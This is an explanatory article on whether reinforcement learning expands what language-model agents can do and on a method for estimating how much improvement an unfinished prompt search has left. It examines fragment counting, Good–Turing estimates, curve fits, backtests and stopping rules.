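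The results are the opposite for agents, which use tools over several rounds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained agent's lead grew as the number of attempts increased. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found trained agents consistently ahead. Yue and colleagues had suggested training over several rounds as one way to overcome the limit they observed.

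A trained agent's lead over the base agent can widen without an entirely new strategy. Suppose a task has five rounds, and the base agent makes the right choice in each with probability 0.2. It completes the task about three times in 10,000 attempts, so its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 27%. If training raises the probability to 0.6 per round, the chance of at least one success in just 16 attempts is 73%. The first of the two agent studies found a similar effect, in which training shifted the agent towards strategies it already used that more often led to a correct answer.

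### Solutions too rare for the test

Much of the disagreement may come from the number of attempts. A strategy that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has only a 1% chance of appearing in 1,024 samples, so a test of that size would almost certainly miss it. Training can involve far more attempts. The longest run by Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step and eight attempts per problem, or about 460,000 attempts over 450 steps. If the strategy could work on any of those problems, it would appear four or five times, and training could reinforce it. A strategy that succeeds once in ten million attempts would probably never appear.

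*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), also from November, found such a threshold in a small artificial world. Below the threshold, when few groups of attempts were likely to contain a success with a new action, training only strengthened the model's existing behavior. Above it, the model learned the action and also applied it under other rules. The researchers could estimate the expected number of successful groups before training, but they have not yet tested the prediction by training a full-sized language model.

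## Prompt fragments: estimating what a search has not yet found

When a search for better prompts stops making progress, a much better prompt may still exist. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, try to estimate how much improvement is left. They collect short prompt fragments, such as "no filler words", and use repeats among them to estimate how many they have missed. Then they estimate how much the missing fragments would add to the score.

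Their wider aim is to find out which concepts one language model can explain to another in words. For that they need the best possible explanation, or at least an idea of how far theirs falls short of it. In principle, their method lets them stop searching once they have 95% confidence that the prompt scores within a chosen tolerance of the best one the search could reach. In the benchmark runs, the program instead stopped adding fragments at a fixed limit, usually 48.

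### Testing a fragment by its effect

The fragments have three possible sources: advice on the web, direct requests to a language model, and the records of a prompt optimiser called GEPA. GEPA runs a prompt on sample tasks, has a language model reflect on what went wrong, and tests revisions (*GEPA*, 2025). Spangher and colleagues extract every change it made. They list the fragments' sources for three benchmarks, and none came from the web. For HotpotQA, for example, 60 of the 68 fragments came from direct requests and the other eight from GEPA's records.

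To test a fragment, the researchers add it to a starting prompt, run the model on 100 questions and record the change in score. After this single test, every candidate enters the pool of fragments they count, whatever the result, and a positive result only makes it eligible for the final prompt. This rule comes from an appendix, which corrects the main text's statement that only fragments with a repeatable benefit enter the pool.

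One run on 100 questions is also a weak test. Suppose a useless fragment changes the result on ten questions, each as likely to go from wrong to right as the reverse. The score would still rise 38% of the time. Later steps remove some of these false successes. The program adds eligible fragments one at a time, starting with the largest gain, and keeps the best-scoring combination. It then drops any fragment whose removal doesn't lower the score and retries those it skipped. It checks the new prompt on separate questions and returns to the starting prompt if the new one scores no better.

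A test of single fragments could also reject fragments that help only in combination. The researchers tried 120 random pairs of rejected fragments on HoVer, another benchmark. After repeated scoring, none did better than pairs of fragments with their words shuffled.

### What the search gained

The table compares the resulting prompts with GEPA's on the small model Qwen3-8B. GEPA had at least as many model calls on every benchmark except PUPA, where it had about 1% fewer.

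| Benchmark | GEPA | Fragment search | Fragments in the final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.567 | 0.643 | 28 |
| HoVer | 0.497 | 0.567 | 41 |
| PUPA | 0.638 | 0.685 | 1 |
| AIME | 0.323 | 0.357 | 1 |
| IFBench | 0.417 | 0.442 | 23 |
| LiveBench | 0.695 | 0.710 | 0 |

The first four differences are statistically significant. The paper's headline gain of "up to 14%" is relative and corresponds to about seven points out of 100 on HoVer. On LiveBench the final check rejected every fragment, so that row compares two of GEPA's own prompts.

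Results also vary between runs. Three GEPA runs on HotpotQA, each with 16,700 calls, scored 0.567, 0.413 and 0.402, and the table reports only the best score. When Spangher and colleagues repeated their own selection on HoVer, the two new prompts scored about three points lower than the original, though still higher than GEPA's. These results are good evidence that the search finds useful prompts, but they don't show how much it missed.

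### Counting fragments by their wording

To estimate how many fragments are missing, the researchers have to decide which ones are the same. NoveltyBench counts two answers as different if a reader would benefit from seeing both. The equivalent test for prompts would be whether two fragments change the same results, but Spangher and colleagues compare words instead. They divide the number of words two fragments share by the number of distinct words across both, and try cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.25. Three invented pairs show how this can differ from comparing behaviour.

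| Pair of fragments | Overlap | At 0.5 | At 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never use filler words"; "Always use filler words" | 0.60 | Same | Same |
| "Give only the entity name"; "Answer with only the name" | 0.43 | Different | Same |
| "Be brief"; "Keep answers short" | 0 | Different | Different |

The first pair gives opposite instructions, while the last pair gives nearly identical ones. The researchers already run fragments on a shared set of questions, so they could compare which answers each fragment changes. But a fragment that changes only two or three answers would give them little to compare.

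For the count, they generated three batches of 60 fragments for each of five benchmarks. They plotted the Good–Turing missing mass, f1/n, as the sample grew, and averaged the curve over 150 random orderings because the original sequence was grouped by type of request.

At the 0.5 cutoff, nearly every fragment forms its own class and the missing mass stays near 1, so Chao's formula gives no useful total. At 0.25, the missing mass falls, and the estimated totals are 177 for AIME, 337 for HotpotQA and 550 for IFBench. The paper concludes that whether the supply of fragments seems to run out depends on how finely one separates them, not on the task.

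The totals are uncertain even with the cutoff fixed. Fragments from the same batch are not independent draws, just as the answers in one worker's list are not independent when several workers each list the US states. Leaving out one of the three batches changes the HotpotQA estimate from 337 to between 159 and 498, depending on which batch is left out.

The estimate also covers only what these sources tend to produce. When a more capable model suggested the fragments, the total rose from 337 to 1,061. Some changes to a prompt, such as a different tone or persona, may not divide into fragments, so they would not turn up even with unlimited further draws.

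### Few missing fragments, much missing value

The number of missing fragments doesn't show how useful they would be. On PUPA, the final prompt used only one of the 120 fragments in the pool. The next table describes two imaginary searches, each after 200 draws.

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments seen once | 3 | 60 |
| Fragments seen twice | 2 | 5 |
| Estimated number unseen | 1 | 295 |
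| Missing mass | 1.5% | 30% |
| Gain from all the unseen fragments | 10 points | 2 points |

In search A, the one missing fragment is an instruction to check the arithmetic, and adding it would raise the score by ten points. In search B, the 295 missing fragments all correct the answers to the same two questions out of 100, so together they would add only two points. Someone who looked only at the number of missing fragments would stop search A and continue search B, missing the larger gain.

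Chung and colleagues estimated totals from incomplete databases, such as how many people work in the US technology industry. To do this, they had to estimate both how many companies were missing and how many employees those companies had. Their simplest method multiplies the estimated number of missing companies by the average size of the known ones. This tends to overestimate the total, because large companies are better known and appear in more sources. A variant uses the average size of companies that appear only once, since the missing ones are probably more like those.

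Prompt fragments show the opposite pattern. On four of five benchmarks, fragments found once improved the score more than those found three or more times. On HotpotQA, the average gain was 0.027 for fragments found once and 0.004 for those found three or more times. Unlike the employee counts of different companies, these gains can't simply be added, because fragments often correct the same answers. If 250 fragments were missing and each added 0.027, the total gain would be 6.75, but the score cannot exceed 1. On HotpotQA, the sum of the fragments' separate gains was two to nine times the gain from using them together in a prompt.

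### Fitting a curve to the value

Spangher and colleagues therefore measure the score of the whole prompt as the program adds fragments, and fit a curve such as

a − b·k^(−c)

where k is the number of fragments and a is the level the curve approaches. The plan is to read off the curve at the estimated total number of fragments and subtract the current score. The remainder is the estimated gain still to be found.

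In the published results, however, the estimated gain equals *a* minus the last score, apart from rounding. This is the gain from an unlimited number of fragments, so it is the same whether Chao's formula gives 337 or 1,061. The scores below come mostly from the questions used to choose fragments and are not comparable with the earlier test scores.

| Benchmark | Last score | Estimated remaining gain | Corrected ceiling |
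|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.593 | 0.018 | 0.644 |
| HoVer | 0.560 | 0.032 | 0.660 |
| PUPA | 0.891 | −0.002 | 0.952 |
| AIME | 0.533 | −0.053 | 0.633 |
| IFBench | 0.855 | 0.001 | 0.892 |
| LiveBench | 0.658 | 0.121 | 0.778 |

The negative gains make no sense, since the best possible prompt cannot score lower than the current one. They arose because the original fit allowed the curve to fall. The corrected fit requires that the curve never fall and that its limit be at least as high as the best score already seen.

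On every benchmark except LiveBench, the corrected ceiling equals that best score, so the method assigns no value to the missing fragments, as the paper acknowledges. On LiveBench, the ceiling is only 0.010 above the best score. On AIME, the best score was 19 out of 30 and the last was 16, a difference the paper attributes to chance. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high, so the ceiling may partly reflect luck.

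Both types of curve used in the paper must level off, whatever data they are fitted to. The order of the fragments also flattens the curve, because the program adds those with the largest individual gains first. A fragment nobody has found yet could belong near the start of that order. The paper acknowledges that if rare fragments are more valuable, the end of the curve underestimates the value of the missing ones.

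### What the backtests measure

To check the forecasts, the researchers fitted a curve to the first part of each sequence and predicted the later scores. The median error was 0.018 for predictions one to three fragments ahead, 0.020 for four to eight, and 0.029 for nine or more. The paper's introduction gives an error of about 5% partway through a run. That may be the same result expressed as a percentage, since 0.029 is about 5% of a score of 0.6.

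These errors are small, but the gains being predicted are also small. The estimated remaining gain was 0.032 or less on every benchmark except LiveBench. Over the last fifth of each sequence, the fitted curves rose by at most 0.0004 per fragment, or about 0.003 over eight fragments, so a forecast of no change might have been just as accurate there.

A small median error also doesn't make the curve's limit a reliable ceiling. Later scores exceeded the original limit 27% of the time, while a 95% guarantee allows 5%. With the corrections and at least eight points to fit, the rate fell to 2.4% over the next eight fragments. It was still 8.9% on IFBench, so the paper describes the ceiling as calibrated on six sequences rather than proven.

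A more basic limitation is that the backtests predict the effect of fragments the researchers had already found and ranked. A better test would hold back one of the three batches, build the best prompt from the other two, and measure how much the third batch improves it. This would show how much unseen fragments help, at least when they come from the same source.

### When to stop searching

Many programs use a simpler rule and stop after a period without progress. *MAPRO* (2025), which optimises prompts for groups of cooperating models, stops when none of the last few rounds (for example, three) has improved the score by more than a small amount.

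Other rules rely on how common the missing items could be. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) proposes stopping when, with a chosen probability, no unseen item has a frequency above a set limit. With a limit of 2%, this rule might well end search A before it finds the valuable fragment, which has a frequency of only about 1.5%, and so lose ten points. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which is about a program for clustering data, adds that a rule based on the Good–Turing estimate alone may stop too early in small samples, where the estimate varies a lot.

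A rule based on remaining gain compares the cost of another step with

chance of an improvement × expected size of the improvement

The next draw adds an average of 0.015 × 10 = 0.15 points in search A and 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 points in search B, though further draws in search B add nothing after the first success. If a draw must add at least 0.1 points on average to be worthwhile, both searches should continue for now, and search A may need about 67 more draws to succeed.

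*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of rule on recorded runs of AI agents that spent hours on engineering and programming tasks and received a score for each attempt. It compared runs of the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. Runs that had gone a long time without progress were less likely to improve in the next step, but their improvements were no smaller. The size of an improvement depended on headroom, the distance between a run's best score and the level that other runs reach. A run ten points behind the others made improvements 6.5 points larger on one benchmark and 8.7 points larger on the other.

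Their program used other models' scores on the same task to estimate headroom, meaning how much the score could still improve, and stopped a run when the expected gain no longer justified the time. At half the usual time budget, it beat the best simpler strategies by 5.9 and 5.4 points out of 100. These margins were only 2.6 and 1.2 points when the program used the time since the last improvement instead of headroom. The results come from replaying old runs, so they assume agents would behave the same way under the new rule.

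For prompts, headroom is harder to measure. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) defines it as the difference between the current score and the best score that any change of text could achieve, and notes that a finite experiment generally cannot observe it. A better prompt shows only that the headroom was at least as large as the improvement. Still, a separate search can reveal headroom after one run's score has stopped improving. The best of GEPA's three runs on HotpotQA scored 0.165 higher than the weakest, which reached 0.402, so the weakest run's prompt had at least that much headroom.
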